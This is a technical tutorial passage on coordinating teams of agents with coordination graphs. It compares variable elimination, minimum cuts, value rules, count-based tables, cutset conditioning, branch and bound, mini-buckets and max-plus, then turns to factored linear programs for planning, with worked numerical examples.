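Suppose three robots each choose radio channel A or B. Robot 1 earns 5 for choosing A, robot 2 earns 2 for choosing B, and robot 3 earns 4 for choosing B. The bonuses for agreeing are 3 for robots 1 and 2, 2 for robots 2 and 3, and 1 for robots 1 and 3. The method has three steps:

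1. Draw a node for each robot and one for each channel.
2. Connect each robot to a channel with an edge whose weight is the robot's own payoff for it. Connect each pair of robots with an edge whose weight is their bonus.
3. Find the set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal separates channel A from channel B. Each robot chooses the channel on its side of the cut.

The edges in the cut represent the payoffs that the team gives up. The payoffs and bonuses add up to 17. The smallest cut separates robot 1 from the other two and has weight $3 + 1 = 4$, so the best total is $17 - 4 = 13$, with robot 1 on A and the others on B. If a hundred robots all shared bonuses with one another, the width would be 99 and the largest table in elimination would have $2^{99}$ entries. Standard algorithms would still easily solve the cut problem, which would have 102 nodes and at most 5,150 edges.

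More generally, the method works for two actions, 0 and 1, if every pairwise table satisfies

$$Q(0,0) + Q(1,1) \;\ge\; Q(0,1) + Q(1,0).$$

The four traffic lights from the first section meet this condition. For example, a payoff of 4 when both lights show E equals −2, plus 2 for each light that shows E, plus 2 if the lights match. A minimum cut could therefore give the best joint action for a city of such lights, even on a square grid too wide for elimination. The rule about the closed bridge breaks the condition because it replaces a payoff for agreement with $-\infty$.

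Max Cut also violates this condition, since it rewards neighbours for differing. On a grid, this can be fixed by swapping the names of the two actions for every other agent, in a chessboard pattern, which turns each reward for differing into a reward for agreeing. On a graph with cycles of odd length, no such renaming works for all pairs, which is why the proof about SAT uses these cycles. With three or more actions, even rewards for agreement make the problem NP-hard in general.

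### Rules that apply only in some contexts

A table over several agents lists every combination of their actions, even if most make no difference. Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller, in *Context Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs*, replace tables with value rules. Each rule has a context, which fixes some state variables and actions, and a number to add to the total when the context applies. For example, a rule might subtract 1,000 if two agents face each other in a narrow hallway and both move forward. When they are not in the hallway, the rule does not apply and they don't need to coordinate.

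Suppose three robots clear debris, and each either pushes or waits. The rules are:

- If robots 1 and 2 push, add 5.
- If robot 1 waits while robots 2 and 3 push, add 1.
- If the passage is blocked and robots 1 and 3 push, subtract 8.

Eliminating robot 1 gives the following conditional payoffs:

| Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Passage blocked | Passage clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushes | pushes | 1 | 5 |
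| pushes | waits | 5 | 5 |
| waits | pushes | 0 | 0 |
| waits | waits | 0 | 0 |

If the passage is blocked, the result depends on both remaining robots, so they have to coordinate. If it is clear, the four entries reduce to one rule, which adds 5 if robot 2 pushes. Robot 3's action appears in the second rule but doesn't affect the result, because robot 1 does better by pushing than by waiting for the extra 1. If the second rule were worth 6, the result would still depend on robot 3. Whether agents have to coordinate can therefore depend on the payoffs as well as the state, and the coordination graph does not record either.

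Guestrin and colleagues point out that the number of rules never exceeds the bound for tables and is sometimes exponentially smaller. But handling rules adds overhead. They tested the method on planning for computer networks, where each agent decides whether to reboot its machine. When the machines formed a ring, using rules took about twice as long as using tables, because the tables were already small.

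Rules did much better than tables when every machine could send bad packets to machine 1. Machine 1's future state then depends on all the other machines, so a table for it grows exponentially with the size of the network. But machine 1 receives packets from only one machine at each step, so each rule needs to include only one sender. The number of rules grew linearly with the size of the network, and the total running time grew quadratically.

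### Payoffs that depend on how many agents act

In some teams, the number of agents that act matters, but not which ones. Robbel and colleagues call this anonymous influence. If a function depends only on how many of $k$ two-action agents choose action 1, it can be stored as $k+1$ numbers instead of $2^k$. For 20 agents, that is 21 numbers instead of 1,048,576.

Elimination can work on these short tables directly. Let $g(c)$ be the payoff when $c$ agents act. When we remove one agent, it either acts or does not, so if $c$ of the others act, the best value is

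$$e(c) = \max\{\,g(c),\; g(c+1)\,\}.$$

This is again a function of a count, with one entry fewer. In the Platonia Dilemma from the second section, the team of six earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram, so the payoffs for zero to six senders are (0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Removing one agent gives (6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0), and removing the other five leaves 6. In the second pass, if ties go to not sending, the first five agents to choose do not send. The agent removed first then compares $g(0) = 0$ with $g(1) = 6$ and sends.

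The first pass takes 21 comparisons for six agents and 465 for thirty. The coordination graph is complete and has the same width as before; only the tables are smaller.

Individual preferences fit into this scheme, because an agent can add its own payoff to each side of the comparison when it is removed. Payoffs between particular pairs are harder to handle, because an agent whose identity matters needs its own place in the table, and each such agent doubles the table's size.

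Groups can also overlap. Robbel and colleagues give an example with nine agents in three overlapping groups of five, five and four members. A full table has $2^9 = 512$ entries. An earlier method, which splits the agents into groups that do not overlap, needs 288. Robbel and colleagues store one entry for each combination of the three counts, which takes $6 \times 6 \times 5 = 180$. Some of these combinations are impossible because an agent in two groups adds to both counts. The algorithm never looks up the entries for those combinations, and Robbel and colleagues prove that it finds the same maximum as ordinary elimination.

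They tested the method on controlling a disease in a network, where some nodes have an agent that can vaccinate. Each infected neighbour transmits the disease with probability 0.6, so a healthy, unvaccinated node's chance of infection depends only on how many of its neighbours are infected. With $c$ infected neighbours, it is $1 - 0.4^c$. On ten random networks with 30 nodes, the elimination step took a quarter of the usual time on average. The linear program that computes the value function took 16% of the usual time and gave the same solution. On one network, the linear program's time fell from 1,086 seconds to 25.

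Ordinary elimination could not handle a denser network with 50 nodes and 25 agents. The count-based method could, and Robbel and colleagues report that its policy outperformed a simple rule that vaccinates nodes only once they are infected by roughly a factor of three. That rule was not significantly better than acting at random. The comparison shows that the larger problem is worth solving, but it doesn't show how close the policy is to the best one, because the best policy for a network of this size is unknown.

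### Private information

So far, the agents have known the relevant state before choosing. If each has private information and they cannot communicate, the team needs a policy for each agent that assigns an action to each possible observation. Game theorists call an agent's private information its type, and a one-step problem of this kind a Bayesian game.

Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2011), in *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*, give an example with two firefighters at a burning house. Each sees a different house, on opposite sides of the first, but can't tell reliably whether it is on fire. Each can stay or go to the house it sees. In this example, the best policy is for one firefighter always to stay and the other to leave if it sees flames. This policy is worth 3.10 on average, compared with 3.08 if both go to any flames they see.

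An agent with $m$ actions and $T$ types has $m^T$ policies. If each agent is a variable whose values are its policies, the tables become very large. With four actions and four types, an agent has 256 policies, and a table for two agents has 65,536 entries.

However, each agent has only one type in any play of the game, so the expected payoff is a sum with one term for each combination of types. Each term depends only on what the agents do when they have those types. This property is called type independence, and every Bayesian game has it. It lets us make a separate variable for each agent and type. In the same example, the large table becomes 16 small ones with 16 entries each, or 256 numbers in total.

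Elimination cannot make good use of it. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, in *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games*, prove that if the largest payoff function involves $k$ agents and each agent has at least $T$ types, the induced width of the new graph satisfies

$$w \ge (k-1)\,T.$$

The first variable eliminated from that payoff function represents one agent with one type. It shares a term with every type of each of the other $k-1$ agents, because any of those types could occur together with it. Its conditional payoff function must therefore cover at least $(k-1)T$ variables. With two agents that have four types and four actions each, this function has at least $4^4 = 256$ entries, as many as one agent has policies.

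Splitting agents into types can make elimination slower. With three agents in a chain and two types each, eliminating the variables from left to right produces a table over three variables, with $m^3$ entries. If each agent instead has one variable whose values are its whole policies, the same order needs a table with only $m^2$ entries.

Max-sum, also called max-plus, passes messages that each involve one term and one variable. It therefore never builds these large tables, and the computation per round is exponential only in $k$. For payoffs between pairs of agents, this computation grows with the cube of the number of types.

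Oliehoek and colleagues ran max-sum on random games with four types and four actions per agent and a limit of 30 seconds. It could handle up to 725 agents when each type had its own variable, but only 50 when the variables' values were whole policies. In smaller games, where exact methods could compute the optimum, max-sum always found it. The largest teams had no known optimum to compare against, though the total payoff kept growing in proportion to the number of payoff functions.

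## What to do when the graph is too dense

Sometimes even the best elimination order takes too much time or memory, and the payoffs have no special structure that would make the problem easy. The team must then use more time to save memory and still get the exact answer, accept an answer with a known margin of error, accept one with no guarantee, or leave out some of the payoff functions.

### Fixing the actions of a few agents

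If we fix agent 1's action in the four-agent ring, $Q_1$ depends only on agent 2's action and $Q_3$ only on agent 3's, which leaves the chain 2–4–3. We solve this chain once for each of agent 1's actions. Each pair of numbers in the table is for $a_4 = 0$ and $a_4 = 1$.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 can add | Agent 3 can add | Total | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 9 | 3, 4 | 8, 13 | 13 |
| 1 | 6, 6 | 5, 3 | 11, 9 | 11 |

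The better result is 13, the same maximum as before. No table here covers more than one agent, while ordinary elimination needed tables over two. Both methods evaluate 22 candidates. Here, each chain takes 10 and the final comparison takes 2. Dechter (2013), in *Topological Parameters for time-space tradeoff*, also gives the ring as a case where the two methods have identical time bounds.

This method, called cutset conditioning, does not require the fixed agents to break every cycle. Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *On finding minimal w-cutset*, define a $w$-cutset as a set of agents whose removal leaves a graph of treewidth at most $w$. If the set has $c$ agents with $k$ actions each, elimination runs on the remaining agents once for each of the $k^c$ combinations of fixed actions. No table has more than $k^w$ entries, and all the runs together take at most about $n\,k^{w+c+1}$ sums.

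Conditioning cannot improve on the time bound of elimination with the best order. Suppose we condition on $c$ agents and the remaining graph has induced width $w$. Ordinary elimination could remove the other agents first and these $c$ agents last. Each agent would then have at most $w + c$ neighbours when it is removed, so the treewidth of the whole graph is at most $w + c$. *Cutset Sampling for Bayesian Networks* (2011) therefore recommends conditioning only when the width is too large for the available memory.

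Suppose a team with ten actions per agent has width 10, so its largest table takes 80 GB. If fixing two well-connected agents lowers the width to 8, the largest table shrinks to 0.8 GB. The team must solve 100 of these smaller problems, so the time bound stays the same. The problems are independent, so several computers can share them.

Conditioning can also be far slower than elimination. Suppose ten rings of traffic lights are connected in a chain, with one road joining each ring to the next. The treewidth is 2, so with five actions per light the largest table has 25 entries. To remove all the cycles by conditioning, we would have to fix one light in every ring, which gives $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, combinations. *Recursive conditioning* avoids much of this repetition by splitting the graph into pieces, solving them separately and storing results for reuse. *New Advances in Inference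 by Recursive Conditioning* (Allen and Darwiche, 2003) describes how the user can set the exact number of values to store, based on the available memory. If there is room for all of them, recursive conditioning needs time and memory comparable to elimination.

A compromise between elimination and conditioning can sometimes save memory with little extra time. In one of Dechter's examples, which has eight variables with $k$ values each, elimination takes time of order $k^4$ and memory of order $k^3$. Conditioning inside parts of the graph reduces the memory to order $k^2$ and keeps the time at order $k^4$. Reducing the memory further, to order $k$, raises the time to order $k^5$.

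Finding the smallest set of agents to fix is NP-complete, but Bidyuk and Dechter give a simple greedy rule. It starts from a good elimination order and lists each agent together with its neighbours at the time of its removal. It then repeatedly fixes the agent that appears in the most lists that still have more than $w+1$ members. The rule can miss the smallest set because it uses only one elimination order. In one of their examples, fixing a single agent removes every cycle, but at least two appear necessary under the order they start from.

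### Searching with bounds

Conditioning solves the remaining problem for every combination of the fixed actions, even those that cannot lead to the best joint action. Branch and bound also fixes actions one agent at a time, but after each choice it computes an upper bound on the total value the team can still achieve. It discards the choice if this bound is no higher than the best total found so far.

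The simplest bound adds up the largest entry in each table that is still possible. In the ring, it gives these values:

| Actions fixed so far | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $Q_3$ | $Q_4$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1=0$ | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| $a_1=1$ | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| $a_1=0,\ a_2=0$ | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| $a_1=0,\ a_2=1$ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| $a_1=0,\ a_2=0,\ a_3=0$ | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
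| $a_1=0,\ a_2=0,\ a_3=1$ | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

If the search always follows the higher bound, it fixes the first three agents at 0, 0 and 1. Agent 4's two actions then give totals of 7 and 13. The skipped choices have bounds of 13, 8 and 12, so none can exceed 13, and the search ends. It has proved that $(0,0,1,1)$ is optimal after computing the totals of only two of the sixteen joint actions.

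*Exploiting Structure in the Boolean Weighted Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (2026) calls branch and bound the most mainstream approach to such problems and cites the free program toulbar2 as representative of the state of the art. Because toulbar2 minimises costs, the designer of a team would subtract each payoff from the largest one in its table. $Q_2$, with payoffs 1, 5, 3 and 0, becomes a table of costs 4, 0, 2 and 5. *Virtual Arc Consistency for Linear Constraints in Cost Function Networks* (2025) explains that toulbar2 by default does extra computation on the tables at every step of the search to get tighter bounds than the simple one above.

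The program can also stop early. According to the *Proceedings of the 2026 XCSP3 Competition* (2026), it tries to find good solutions quickly and reports how far each could be from the optimum.

Branch and bound needs no huge tables, but its running time is hard to predict. In the worst case, the bounds exclude nothing and the search visits every joint action. The search can also take very different times in two states with the same coordination graph, because the bounds depend on the payoffs, whereas elimination takes the same number of sums in both. This unpredictability may be acceptable for a planner that can wait for an answer, but it may not be for a robot that must act at fixed times.

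### Splitting a large maximisation

When an agent has too many neighbours for a single table, Dechter and Rish (2003), in *Mini-Buckets*, split its functions into smaller groups and maximise over the agent's action separately in each group. This can only raise the result:

$$\max_{a_i}\,[\,Y(a_i) + Z(a_i)\,] \;\le\; \max_{a_i} Y(a_i) + \max_{a_i} Z(a_i).$$

On the right-hand side, the agent may use one action in $Y$ and another in $Z$, so the final value is an upper bound on the true maximum.

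In the ring, agent 4 appears in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$. Maximising $Q_2$ over $a_4$ gives 5 if agent 2 plays 0 and 3 if it plays 1. Maximising $Q_4$ gives 3 if agent 3 plays 0 and 2 if it plays 1. These are two tables over one agent each, so there is no new edge between agents 2 and 3. We then eliminate the other agents as usual:

- Agent 3 can add 4 if agent 1 plays 0 and 5 if agent 1 plays 1.
- Agent 2 can add 9 if agent 1 plays 0 and 6 if agent 1 plays 1.
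- Agent 1 compares $4 + 9 = 13$ with $5 + 6 = 11$.

The upper bound is 13. In the second pass, agents 1, 2 and 3 choose actions 0, 0 and 1. Agent 4 then picks a single action to maximise $Q_2 + Q_4$, and that action is 1. This joint action is worth 13, the same as the upper bound, so it must be optimal, although the calculation used no two-agent tables other than the original ones.

The bound can be looser than this. If $Q_3(0,0)$ were 2 instead of 0, the true maximum would still be 13, but the upper bound would be 14. The second pass would choose $(0,0,0,1)$, which is worth 11. The error arises because the bound counts both the largest value of $Q_2$, which requires agent 4 to play 1, and the largest value of $Q_4$, which requires agent 4 to play 0. The team would know only that the maximum lies between 11 and 14, so its choice is at most 3 below the best. This gap is an upper bound on $\delta$,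 the loss from approximate maximisation in the earlier bound of $2\varepsilon + \delta$.

A parameter $i$ limits how many agents each group may involve, including the one being removed. With $r$ payoff functions and $k$ actions per agent, time and memory are of order $r\,k^i$. If $i$ is at least one more than the induced width, no splitting is needed and the result is exact. A team can start with a small $i$ and increase it until the gap is small enough or time runs out.

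Dechter and Rish tested this on finding the most probable configuration of random networks with two values per variable. Since probabilities multiply, they measured the gap as a ratio between the upper bound and the probability of the configuration found. These are the averages for 100 variables:

| $i$ | 130 links: ratio | Time | 200 links: ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 476 | 0.1 s | 1,350,428 | 0.2 s |
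| 8 | 14.6 | 0.3 s | 9,054 | 0.5 s |
| 14 | 3.0 | 3.7 s | 724 | 10.5 s |
| 17 | 1.7 | 24.8 s | 402 | 75.3 s |

For the denser networks, even $i = 20$ left the upper bound about 100 times higher than the probability of the configuration found after nine minutes. Much of this gap may come from the upper bound being too high. On networks with 60 variables and 90 links, which could be solved exactly, $i = 8$ was about 72 times faster than full elimination. The best configuration was on average 1.9 times as probable as the one found, while the upper bound was 2.8 times too high. In 80% of cases, the configuration found was at least half as probable as the best.

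The bounds can also guide a branch-and-bound search, as in Kask and Dechter's *A General Scheme for Automatic Generation of Search Heuristics from Specification Dependencies* (2001). In the ring, the mini-bucket tables give bounds of 13 and 11 for agent 1's two actions, while adding up the largest entries gives 14 and 13.

### Max-plus

Max-plus avoids large tables by having neighbours repeatedly exchange short messages. A message from agent $i$ to its neighbour $j$ contains one number for each of $j$'s actions. Kok and Vlassis define it by a formula that we can split into two steps. For each of its own actions, agent $i$ first adds the latest messages from all its neighbours except $j$ to its own payoff $Q_i$, if it has one:

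$$b_{ij}(a_i) = \sum_{k \in N(i)\setminus j} \mu_{ki}(a_i) + Q_i(a_i).$$

It then includes the payoff it shares with $j$ and keeps the best result for each of $j$'s actions:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = c_{ij} + \max_{a_i} \big[\, b_{ij}(a_i) + Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j) \,\big].$$

The constant $c_{ij}$ is zero for now. All messages start at zero. At any time, each agent can choose the action that maximises

$$g_i(a_i) = Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \mu_{ji}(a_i).$$

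A message is like a conditional payoff function that depends on only one agent's action, however many neighbours the sender has. Messages travel only along the original edges, so the graph never becomes denser. With $m$ actions per agent, computing each message requires comparing $m^2$ combinations of actions. For ten agents with five actions each, all connected to one another, a round of 90 messages takes 2,250 comparisons, while elimination would take about 12 million sums.

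Message passing is exact on a tree. A leaf has no other neighbours, so its message gives the best payoff it can contribute for each action of the receiver. The next agent adds the messages from behind it and passes on the best total for that branch. Since a tree has no cycles, the branches that meet at an agent have no agents in common, and adding their messages counts every payoff once. Once the messages stop changing, $g_i(a_i)$ is the best total the team can achieve if agent $i$ plays $a_i$.

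In the chain 2–4–3 with agent 1 fixed at 0, for example, agent 4 receives the messages $(5, 9)$ and $(3, 4)$. It adds them to get $(8, 13)$ and chooses action 1. Elimination produced the same numbers. If several joint actions are optimal, the agents still have to tell one another their choices in some order, as in elimination.

### What happens on cycles

On a cycle, an agent's message eventually affects the messages it receives. In the full ring, agent 3's message to agent 1 grows from $(13, 12)$ after four rounds to $(26, 25)$ after eight, because each trip around the ring adds the team's whole payoff of 13 again. Kok and Vlassis prevent this growth by normalising each message, choosing $c_{ij}$ so that its entries average zero. Both messages then become $(0.5, -0.5)$. Subtracting the same amount from every entry does not affect which action is best. In this example, the messages converge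 and the agents choose the optimal joint action.

They do not always settle. Suppose three robots each choose radio channel A or B. Each pair earns 1 for choosing different channels, and robot 1 earns an extra 0.4 on channel A. The best total is 2.4, with robot 1 on A and at least one of the others on B.

Because each pair of robots should choose different channels, robot 1's preference for A makes its message to robot 2 favour B, robot 2's message to robot 3 favour A, and robot 3's message back to robot 1 favour B. The same happens in the other direction. After three rounds, robot 1 therefore receives two messages that each favour B by 0.4. Together they outweigh its own 0.4 preference for A, so it switches to B. Three rounds later, the returning messages favour neither channel, so it switches back to A, and this repeats forever. While robot 1 is on B, the team can earn at most 2.

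One remedy for the oscillation is damping, which replaces each new message with a weighted average of the old and new ones. Damping can stop the oscillation without producing a good choice. In this example, the damped messages converge, but the two that reach robot 1 are each 0.2 higher for B than for A. Together they exactly cancel its preference for A, and all three robots end up indifferent between the channels.

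The other remedy is to remember the best joint action so far. After each round, the team computes the actual total for its current joint action and stores the action if that total is higher than any before it. In the example, the robots choose A, B and B after the first round, which is already optimal, so the later oscillation doesn't change the stored result. Kok and Vlassis call this method anytime max-plus.

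A central computer can easily calculate the total payoff, but a distributed team needs extra communication to do so. In the distributed version, an agent triggers an evaluation when it seems worthwhile, for example after a large increase in the messages it receives. The agents temporarily lock their actions, add up their payoffs along a tree that connects the whole team, and send the total back down the tree. Each agent counts half of every payoff it shares with a neighbour, so the total includes each shared payoff once.

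Even with these remedies, max-plus is not guaranteed to find the best joint action on a graph with cycles. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use damped messages on complete graphs of up to ten agents, and they expect the resulting error to grow as the graph becomes denser.

### Elimination and max-plus on 3,000 graphs

Kok and Vlassis compared the two methods on random graphs with 15 agents. They generated 100 graphs for each number of edges from 8 to 37, so agents had between 1.07 and 4.93 neighbours on average. They built each graph by repeatedly connecting the two agents with the fewest neighbours, which spread the edges evenly.

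Each graph had three sets of payoffs. In the first, agents had five actions and every table entry was a random number from a standard normal distribution. The second also had five actions, but one entry in each table was an outlier, drawn from a distribution ten times as wide. The third had ten actions and no outliers. Five actions per agent gave about 30 billion joint actions, and ten gave $10^{15}$. Elimination used the min-degree rule, and max-plus always ran for 100 rounds.

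The width grew quickly with the number of neighbours:

| Average neighbours per agent | Average induced width | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.99 | 0.81 |
| 3 to 4 | 4.94 | 0.77 |
| 4 to 5 | 6.37 | 0.68 |

These widths count only an agent's neighbours, despite the paper's formal definition.

Elimination was faster on graphs with fewer than about 2.5 neighbours per agent. Beyond that its time grew exponentially, while the time for max-plus grew linearly with the number of edges. These are the average times on the densest graphs, with about five neighbours per agent:

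| Actions per agent | Elimination | Max-plus |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.8 s | 10.18 ms |
| 10 | 339.76 s | 31.61 ms |

The figure of 339.76 seconds is too favourable to elimination, because it leaves out the graphs on which the method ran out of memory. With ten actions, this happened on 81 graphs with three to four neighbours per agent, and on 466 of the 700 graphs with more than four.

Kok and Vlassis scored max-plus from 0, the worst possible total payoff, to 1, the best. On graphs with fewer than two neighbours per agent, it came close to the optimum within a few rounds. Without memory, its average score fell as the graphs became denser, and individual runs swung between good and bad joint actions. The score fell less when the payoffs included outliers, because a few very large payoffs made some actions clearly preferable, and fell more when each agent had ten actions. With memory, max-plus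 found near-optimal joint actions in all three sets of tests, though it needed more rounds on denser graphs.

A random joint action would already score about 0.5 on this scale, because the payoffs are symmetric around zero. Computing a score also requires the true optimum, so the ten-action results leave out the graphs that elimination could not solve, which were probably the hardest.

The times come from a 3.4 GHz computer with 2 GB of memory in 2006, and both methods would be much faster today. A computer with 64 GB could also solve many of the graphs that this one could not. But with ten actions per agent, 32 times as much memory leaves room for only one or two more neighbours in the largest table. A hundredfold increase in speed allows two more neighbours with ten actions and not quite three with five. Different hardware or a different number of rounds would move the crossover point,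 but variable elimination's time would still grow exponentially and the other method's linearly.

A later test on complete graphs was less encouraging for max-plus. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, ran it for 100 rounds, without memory, on random problems with three actions per agent and 2 to 18 agents. They used 1,000 random seeds and found the optimum by exhaustive search. As the number of agents grew, max-plus found the best joint action less often and lost more value. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the optimum on all complete graphs.

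### Leaving out edges

If the designer can choose the graph, it may be better to maximise a simpler sum exactly. Let $K$ be the sum of the payoff functions the team keeps and $D$ the sum of those it drops. If $\hat a$ maximises $K$ and $a^*$ is the best joint action for the full sum, then $K(a^*) \le K(\hat a)$, so the loss is at most

$$D(a^*) - D(\hat a) \;\le\; \max_a D(a) - \min_a D(a).$$

Dropping $Q_3$ from the ring leaves a chain. Since $Q_3$ ranges from 0 to 2, the team can lose at most 2. It loses nothing here because the chain's best joint action is still $(0,0,1,1)$. Dropping both $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ leaves two separate pairs and raises the bound to 7. The pairs choose $(0,0,0,0)$, which is worth 8 instead of 13. Tables whose entries are nearly equal are therefore the safest to drop.

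The best edges to keep may differ from state to state. Yang and colleagues let the team pick a new graph at every step from a class on which exact maximisation takes polynomial time. They study two classes:

| | Pairs | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Edges for $n$ agents | $n/2$, rounded down | $n-1$ |
| Choosing the graph | exact, time of order $n^3$ | greedy, time of order $n^3m^2$ |
| Choosing actions on it | exact, time of order $nm^2$ | exact, time of order $nm^2$ |

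For pairs, the method computes the best value each pair of agents could achieve, then uses a standard matching algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total. For trees, it starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that most increases the best achievable total without creating a cycle. This may not find the best tree, but the joint action is always optimal for the tree it chooses.

The team learns its payoff functions while it chooses graphs in this way, so the functions can adapt to the missing edges. There is no proof that the choice of graphs and the values converge. Choosing the graph with the highest estimated value also tends to favor graphs whose values are overestimated, and Yang and colleagues had to correct for this in training.

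The first test was a game with up to 21 agents in groups of three. Each agent that plays action B pays 0.5, and the team earns 2.5 if all three members of a group play it. In each round, only one random group has action B available to all its members, so the best net reward is 1. The method with trees reached this reward for every team size. The main comparison method, which learns a payoff function for every pair of agents and maximises the sum with max-plus, did poorly with 15 or more agents, and its maximisation became much less accurate as the team grew.

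The method did better than the alternatives on three of the six coordination tasks in a benchmark. In one of the three, where 15 sensors had to scan targets together, its reward was more than twice the best competitor's. The best class of graph depended on the task. Pairs did better than trees when 20 predators hunted prey, but trees did much better when ten agents had to surround faster opponents.

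Part of the gain comes from using a simple graph that suits the task, whether or not the graph changes. On the sensor task, where the sensors stand in a 3-by-5 grid, a fixed line of agents did much better than the complete graph. The line connects most of the sensors that have to cooperate. A fixed star did well on another task, but both fixed graphs did badly elsewhere.

A team restricted to a tree or a pairing can represent fewer interactions at once. A tree over 15 agents keeps 14 of the 105 possible pairs, and a pairing keeps only 7. On a task where ten agents share a communication channel, Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed graph that matched the true structure of the problem. With max-plus, its best performance was about the same as that of the changing trees. With exhaustive search, it did better than the trees, so the missing edges did hurt performance on this task. Exhaustive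 search was possible only because ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

### Choosing a method

A designer who has already looked for a better elimination order can work through the options like this:

1. If only memory is short, look for a few agents whose fixed actions would lower the width. Use conditioning if there is time to solve the problem for every combination.
2. If the team can wait for its answer, run a branch-and-bound solver. Stop it early if the gap it reports is small enough.
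3. If the team must act at fixed moments, use max-plus with memory. Run mini-buckets as well, with the largest $i$ that time allows, to get an upper bound on the loss.
4. Test max-plus on smaller versions of the problem that elimination can solve. If it often does badly there, drop the payoff functions with the smallest range until elimination is fast enough, or learn the values on pairs or trees from the start.

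## Using elimination when planning with a known model

A team with a model of how its actions change the world can use variable elimination both in planning and in acting. Before it acts, the team uses elimination to help compute an approximate value function for all states at once. It can then use elimination again to find the best joint action in each state it reaches. In the method of Guestrin and colleagues, which does both, the team computes the weights of its value function offline. At each step, it builds local payoff functions by one-step lookahead and maximises their sum.

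### A linear program for the value function

A linear program finds the numbers that make a weighted sum as small as possible while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. To compute a value function this way, we need one unknown $V(s)$ for each state and one inequality for each state and joint action:

$$V(s) \;\ge\; R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

If $V$ satisfies all of these constraints, no policy has an expected return greater than $V(s)$ starting from $s$. The optimal value function also satisfies them, so it is the smallest solution. The program finds it by minimising $\sum_s \alpha(s) V(s)$, where the $\alpha(s)$ are any positive weights.

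A large system has too many states for this, so the designer writes $V$ as a weighted sum of basis functions, $V(s) = \sum_j w_j h_j(s)$, each depending on a few state variables. The only unknowns are now the weights $w_j$:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_j \alpha_j w_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j w_j h_j(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_j w_j g_j(s,a) \;\text{ for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

Here $g_j$ is the backprojection of $h_j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the average of $h_j$ under the weights $\alpha(s)$. The program has few unknowns, but it still has one constraint for every combination of a state and a joint action.

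### From many constraints to one maximum

All the constraints hold if the tightest one does, so a single constraint can replace them:

$$0 \;\ge\; \max_{s,a} \Big\{ R(s,a) + \sum_j w_j \big[ \gamma\, g_j(s,a) - h_j(s) \big] \Big\}.$$

If the reward is a sum of local terms, so is everything inside the braces, and elimination could compute the maximum for any given weights. But the linear program has to find the weights, so the table entries are expressions such as $0.9w_4 - 0.5$, and which of two such expressions is larger can depend on the unknown weights. Guestrin and colleagues solve this by making each entry of a conditional payoff function a new unknown in the linear program and requiring it to be at least as large as each option.

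For example, suppose four machines stand in a ring. Machine $i$ works ($x_i = 1$) or has failed ($x_i = 0$), and earns 1 per step while it works. Agent $i$ can reboot it at a cost of 0.5, after which it certainly works at the next step. Without a reboot, the chance that it works at the next step depends on its own state and that of the previous machine in the ring:

| Previous machine | Machine $i$ | Chance of working next |
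|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0.9 |
| failed | works | 0.5 |
| works | failed | 0.09 |
| failed | failed | 0.05 |

These chances come from an example in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, where one administrator looks after the whole ring. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the basis functions be a constant, $h_0 = 1$, and $h_i = x_i$ for each machine $i$.

We start by eliminating agent 4's action. It affects only the cost of rebooting machine 4 and the term $w_4(\gamma g_4 - h_4)$, which also depends on $x_3$ and $x_4$. The new function therefore has four entries, and each gets two constraints:

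| $x_3$ | $x_4$ | If agent 4 waits | If agent 4 reboots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $u_{11} \ge -0.19\,w_4$ | $u_{11} \ge -0.1\,w_4 - 0.5$ |
| 0 | 1 | $u_{01} \ge -0.55\,w_4$ | $u_{01} \ge -0.1\,w_4 - 0.5$ |
| 1 | 0 | $u_{10} \ge 0.081\,w_4$ | $u_{10} \ge 0.9\,w_4 - 0.5$ |
| 0 | 0 | $u_{00} \ge 0.045\,w_4$ | $u_{00} \ge 0.9\,w_4 - 0.5$ |

In the first row, rebooting gives the larger value only if $w_4$ is above about 5.6. The program includes both constraints, so we don't need to know in advance which value is larger.

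State variables go the same way. Once agent 1's action is gone too, leaving a table $t$ over $x_4$ and $x_1$, we can eliminate $x_4$. For each combination of $x_1$ and $x_3$, the new entry must satisfy

$$v_{x_1 x_3} \;\ge\; x_4 + t_{x_4 x_1} + u_{x_3 x_4} \qquad \text{for } x_4 = 0 \text{ and } x_4 = 1.$$

At the end, one more constraint says that the total must be at most zero.

The new constraints allow the same weights as the old ones. Each new unknown is at least as large as the maximum it stands for, so if the final total is at most zero, the true maximum is too. Conversely, if the weights satisfy the original constraints, setting each new unknown to the exact maximum it stands for satisfies all the new constraints.

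Each elimination adds one inequality for every sum that ordinary elimination would compute. For a ring of $n$ such machines, the total is $16n - 10$ inequalities, plus the final one. This gives 55 constraints instead of 256 for four machines, and 471 instead of about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ for thirty. In other small problems, the factored program can be larger than the ordinary one. For four machines and a single administrator, *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* counts 115 inequalities and 89 equalities in the factored program, against 80 inequalities in the ordinary one. But the factored program grows with $n^2$ and the ordinary one with $n2^n$.

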